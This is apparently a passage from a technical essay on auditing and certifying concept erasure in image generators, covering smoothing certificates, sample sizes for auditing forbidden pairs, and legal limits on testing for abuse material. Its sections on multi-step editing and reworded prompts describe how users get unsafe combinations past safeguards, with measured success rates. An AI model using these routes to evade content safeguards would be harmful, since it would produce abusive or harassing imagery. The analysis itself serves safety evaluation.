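| Rate at each permitted prompt | Combination at distance σ | Combination at distance 2σ | Largest σ for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 22.2% | no minimum | 0.79d |
| 95% | at least 48.1% | no minimum | 0.61d |
| 99% | at least 81.5% | at least 25.6% | 0.43d |
| 99.9% | at least 96.3% | at least 72.4% | 0.32d |

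The inequality is exact if the joint prompt is the midpoint between the two permitted ones. In other arrangements the noise has to be smaller. Suppose that adding the hat and adding the zebra move the embedding in perpendicular directions, as in the structure that Uselis and colleagues derived for image embeddings. The midpoint between "a zebra" and "a top hat" is then $0.71d$ from each. If $\sigma = d/2.3$, the combination appears in at least 51% of images at that midpoint. By the lemma applied to the combination, it must then appear in at least 5% of images at the joint prompt, which exceeds the 1% limit.

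Even with $\sigma$ at its highest ceiling, 10,000 clean images at the joint prompt certify a 1% limit only out to $0.87\sigma$, or about $0.38d$. The certificate covers a rewording such as "a zebra wearing a tall black silk hat" only if the rewording falls within that distance.

The calculation does not apply if the operator makes a decision before adding the noise, because the lemma describes a generator that receives only the noisy embedding. If a program reads the clean prompt and drops the hat whenever the prompt also names a zebra, the combination can be absent at the joint prompt while both parts can remain at 99% nearby. HGSS already looks up the words of the clean prompt in this way, though it adds no noise afterwards.

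But smoothing no longer protects that decision, which may change abruptly from one wording to the next, so it needs its own guarantee. Erase-and-check could provide one against added text, but it would also block some permitted requests, such as "a zebra beside a man in a top hat", because deleting "beside a man" leaves "a zebra in a top hat".

One could also add noise only in directions that don't separate the joint prompt from its parts. But the certificate would then not cover movement in the remaining directions, which are the ones the embedding moves in when a user adds a hat to the prompt. Smoothing the whole embedding therefore seems to me unsuitable for combinations, unless measurements show that $d$ is much larger than the distance between ordinary rewordings.

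### Half a million pairs

Suppose a service lets users draw any of 1,000 public figures, but never two of them in the same picture. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs. The operator wants to certify that each pair appears together in at most 0.1% of images, with 99% confidence that all the certificates are correct.

The usual method divides the permitted 1% chance of error equally among the pairs. The number of clean images that each pair needs is then

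$$n = \frac{\ln(499{,}500/0.01)}{-\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 17{,}700$$

The table compares this with a list as long as TwoHamsters, the benchmark of unsafe pairs, and with a rule against any three of the people appearing together:

| Combinations | Number | Clean images for each | Total images | Time at one image per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of 51 pairs | 51 | 8,500 | 435,000 | 5 days |
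| All pairs of 1,000 | 499,500 | 17,700 | 8.9 billion | 280 years |
| All triples of 1,000 | 166 million | 23,500 | 3.9 trillion | 124,000 years |

Nearly all of the computation comes from the number of pairs rather than the joint confidence level, since a single pair tested by itself would still need 4,600 images. A thousand machines could test all 499,500 pairs in about 100 days. A large company could do that for an important release, though hardly for every revision, and testing all triples would be infeasible.

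The operator can reduce the number of images by almost three quarters by accepting an all-or-nothing certificate. Suppose the auditor makes 4,600 images for each pair and issues a certificate only if all 2.3 billion are clean. If any pair leaked more than 0.1% of the time, that pair alone would have at most a 1% chance of passing, so the auditor doesn't need to divide the error among the pairs. However, a single leak would leave the operator with no certificate, so the generator's average leakage would have to be about one in three billion for an even chance of passing.

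Adaptive sampling, in which the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to test next, helps mainly with pairs that fail. The auditor can stop testing a pair after its first few leaks and use the remaining images on other pairs. A clean pair still needs its full quota, because the zero-hit bound depends only on the number of clean images.

A clean result for a prompt that names ten people doesn't give a bound for a prompt that names only two of them. Grouping people this way would reduce the number of tests, since each prompt contains 45 pairs and as few as 11,100 prompts could cover all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 people. Laboratories often mix blood samples for the same reason, and their method works because one infected sample makes the whole mixture positive. But a generator asked for ten people may draw only four, and it may leave out someone it would have drawn in a less crowded scene.

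Testing every pair is also unnecessary when only some are forbidden. A short, agreed list of forbidden pairs would be manageable to test, so it is important to know whether anyone can write one.

### Combinations that nobody has listed

Pairs of public figures are easy to list because a simple rule forbids them all. Harmful pairs are harder to list. The TwoHamsters pairs include milk and a banana, which can form a sexual innuendo; a child and an arcade, which can suggest underage gambling; and a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues argue that such meanings depend on changing social and cultural context, so nobody can list them all in advance.

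They formalise the problem with an ideal judge $\mathcal{F}$, which returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. For a set of concepts $V$ and a generator $G$, the combination is the source of the harm if

$$\mathcal{F}(v)=1 \ \text{ for every } v\in V, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathcal{F}\big(G(V)\big)=0$$

This definition is clear if someone can supply $\mathcal{F}$. For zebras, a person can usually stand in for the ideal judge, because people rarely disagree about whether an image shows one. Relations are less clear. Three experts who checked the TwoHamsters samples had an agreement score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is substantial by the usual standards, but a leakage limit of 0.1% means little if competent judges disagree about several images in a hundred.

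For that project's automated check, the researchers gave a vision-language model each unsafe image that had passed the first round of human checks, along with the concepts it contained, the harm the pair might cause and the group it might target. An auditor looking for unknown combinations can't provide that information. The generators also failed most often on hate and harassment, where no single object is harmful by itself, and less often on sexual content and restricted goods, where the unsafe pattern is easier to see.

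An auditor can avoid judging the relation between two objects by counting every image that contains both. This gives a valid upper bound, because the harmful images are a subset of those counted, and it requires only ordinary object detectors. If each detector catches its object 90% of the time, then by the lower Fréchet bound they catch both at least 80% of the time, so the auditor can divide the rate of flagged images by 0.8 to account for misses. The detectors' sensitivity must still be measured on images of the two objects together, since a hat may be harder to recognise on a zebra's head.

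This stand-in works well for a zebra and a top hat, but for a child and an arcade it would count many innocent pictures as failures. A generator could then pass only by not producing those pictures, which would leave the operator with a valid certificate but a much less useful product.

When the list of harmful pairs changes, an auditor who has kept the images from earlier tests can have people or detectors search them for the new pair. Suppose there are three million images, generated from a broad distribution of prompts. If the pair never appears, the auditor can state, without generating more images, that its average rate over that distribution is at most one in a million, at 95% confidence. The auditor would still need a separate test of prompts that ask for the new pair, because few of the original prompts would have done so.

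An auditor can therefore certify that a generator produces none of these 51 pairs, as these judges understood them in December 2026, but not that it produces no harmful combinations at all. A certificate for combinations should include both the list and the date.

### Pictures built in several steps

So far, a user has made one request and received one picture. Editing tools let the user send the picture back and ask for a change. If every request leaks with probability at most $B$, whatever picture the user supplies, then the chance of at least one leak in $k$ requests satisfies

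$$\Pr(\text{a leak in } k \text{ requests}) \;\le\; kB$$

If each edit has at most a 0.1% chance of producing the concept, ten edits would produce it at most 1% of the time. This guarantee requires the 0.1% limit to hold for whatever picture the user supplies. A certificate for text prompts doesn't establish that, and the available certificates for uploaded images cover only slight alterations of a picture the auditor has tested.

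Small alterations also add up, because the radius is measured from the tested picture, not from the latest version. If a test had 10,000 clean edits and a user moves the picture by $0.87\sigma$ in the same direction at each step, the bound on leakage is 1% after the first step, 7% after the second, 28% after the third and 61% after the fourth. The certificate is then nearly worthless, even though each step looks equally small to the user.

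Combinations create a further problem because the last step may be harmless by itself. For example, a user can upload a permitted picture of a zebra and make a permitted request to add a top hat. A generator that satisfies a strict limit for every text prompt can still produce the zebra in a top hat this way.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested a single edit of this kind on three systems, GPT-image-2, Qwen-Image and Step1x. They supplied a safe picture of one concept and asked the system to add the other. The next table compares the results with those for text prompts, in percent:

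| System | Both concepts, from text | Both concepts, after an edit | Unsafe image, from text | Unsafe image, after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.7 | 41.4 | 76.6 | 29.0 |
| Step1x | 85.7 | 47.6 | 81.2 | 34.1 |

Much of editing's apparent safety advantage comes from edits that failed to produce both concepts. When both were present after an edit, the image was unsafe 70% to 73% of the time. The test also allowed only one round, but real users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of producing the unsafe image, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because some edits probably fail every time and others succeed every time. The test doesn't cover several edits in a row.

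An operator can respond by judging the finished picture instead of the request. An output filter checks the zebra and the hat together, however many steps produced them. An auditor could also sample whole editing sessions from the service's logs and count those that end with the combination. This would give an ordinary average-case bound for sessions like those in the logs, but a determined user could behave differently.

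Neither method helps if users combine images outside the generator. Anyone can generate a zebra and a top hat on plain backgrounds and put them together in a photo editor. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) argues that no filter on the meaning of a language model's individual outputs can be complete, partly because users can assemble forbidden results from permitted pieces.

This limit applies to any guarantee about a generator, so it is a weak reason to reject certificates. A certificate's value depends on how much work it leaves to the user. A certificate against zebras wearing hats would achieve little, because a user can paste a hat onto a zebra in a minute. Making a convincing picture of two people in physical contact takes more skill or another AI tool, so preventing the generator from producing one may still be worthwhile.

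### Images that nobody may generate for a test

Every sampling method requires the auditor to run the generator on prompts that might produce the forbidden image. Many countries prohibit doing this for child sexual abuse material. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the United Kingdom even if AI made them. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing their models for this material or exposed them to serious legal risk. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed.

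Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, now allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence for such tests. The tests may examine whether someone built a system to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it to do so. The defence can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The regulations may impose fees and conditions, and may make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine.

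Testers have no defence under the section until those regulations exist, and as of early December 2026 none appear to have been published. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities. The institute is helping to design conditions that stop the images from leaking and protect the researchers who have to see them.

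United States law is stricter. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may generate this material. Hotlines that receive reports may store it but may not test generators for it, and developers can't access it, apart from narrow exceptions. Police may legally run an audit but may lack the money or expertise. Researchers at Stanford have urged Congress to let companies test their models without fear of prosecution, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

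Permission to test wouldn't solve every problem. Establishing a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean images, and if the erasure works, almost none of them will be illegal. But the auditor also needs examples of the illegal material to measure how often the detector misses it. To show with 99% confidence that the detector catches at least half of all leaks, the auditor must test it on at least seven real leaks, and it must catch every one. Someone would have to make those images deliberately and look at them to confirm what they show.

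Most developers therefore avoid such tests or use proxies, which are harmless combinations that stand in for the forbidden one. Kale and colleagues, for example, used hair colour and eyeglasses. A certificate for a proxy holds for the proxy, but no theorem connects the proxy's leakage to the real target's. In Kale and colleagues' experiments, a third more training portraits with eyeglasses made the combination more than ten times as common, so a proxy whose parts appear in the training data more or less often than the target's could easily give a misleading result.

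Using many proxies would help somewhat. If an auditor draws 59 harmless pairs at random from a large collection, the developer erases each in the same way, and every pair meets the limit, then the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the collection would meet it too. This doesn't certify the forbidden combination, because that combination wasn't drawn at random. Developers filter its training images more carefully than those of a zebra or a hat, and attackers try much harder to recover it.

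Kale and colleagues conclude that solving the problem requires formal guarantees about what a generator can produce. They criticise concept erasure because its guarantees are only probabilistic, and want exact unlearning, which would guarantee that the illegal images in a training set have no effect on the output. That would be valuable for the children in those images, but it wouldn't by itself prevent concept fusion, which they list as a separate open problem.

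They also suggest audits that stop before denoising finishes, so that no complete image exists. An auditor could count suspicious latents, but would still need to know how often a suspicious latent leads to a forbidden image. Measuring this directly means finishing some of the images.

A developer can instead give up one of the parts. If the developer erases all sexual content, the upper Fréchet bound limits every combination that includes it, and the auditor can do most of the testing on lawful prompts about adults. The bound must also hold for the forbidden prompts, which the auditor can't run. Smoothing can in principle extend the bound to those prompts, because the lemma covers every embedding within the certified radius, whether or not anyone generates an image from it. The noise also doesn't restore the combination, because the developer is no longer trying to keep both parts.

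The certificate would cover the forbidden prompt only if that prompt lay within the certified radius of a lawful one. With 10,000 clean images and a 1% limit, the radius is again only $0.87\sigma$, and a 1% limit is far too lenient for this material. With a limit of one in a million, an auditor would need more than 6.9 million clean images for the lawful prompt to certify any radius above zero at 99.9% confidence. The auditor can at least measure the distance between the two prompts in advance, because computing a prompt's embedding produces no image.
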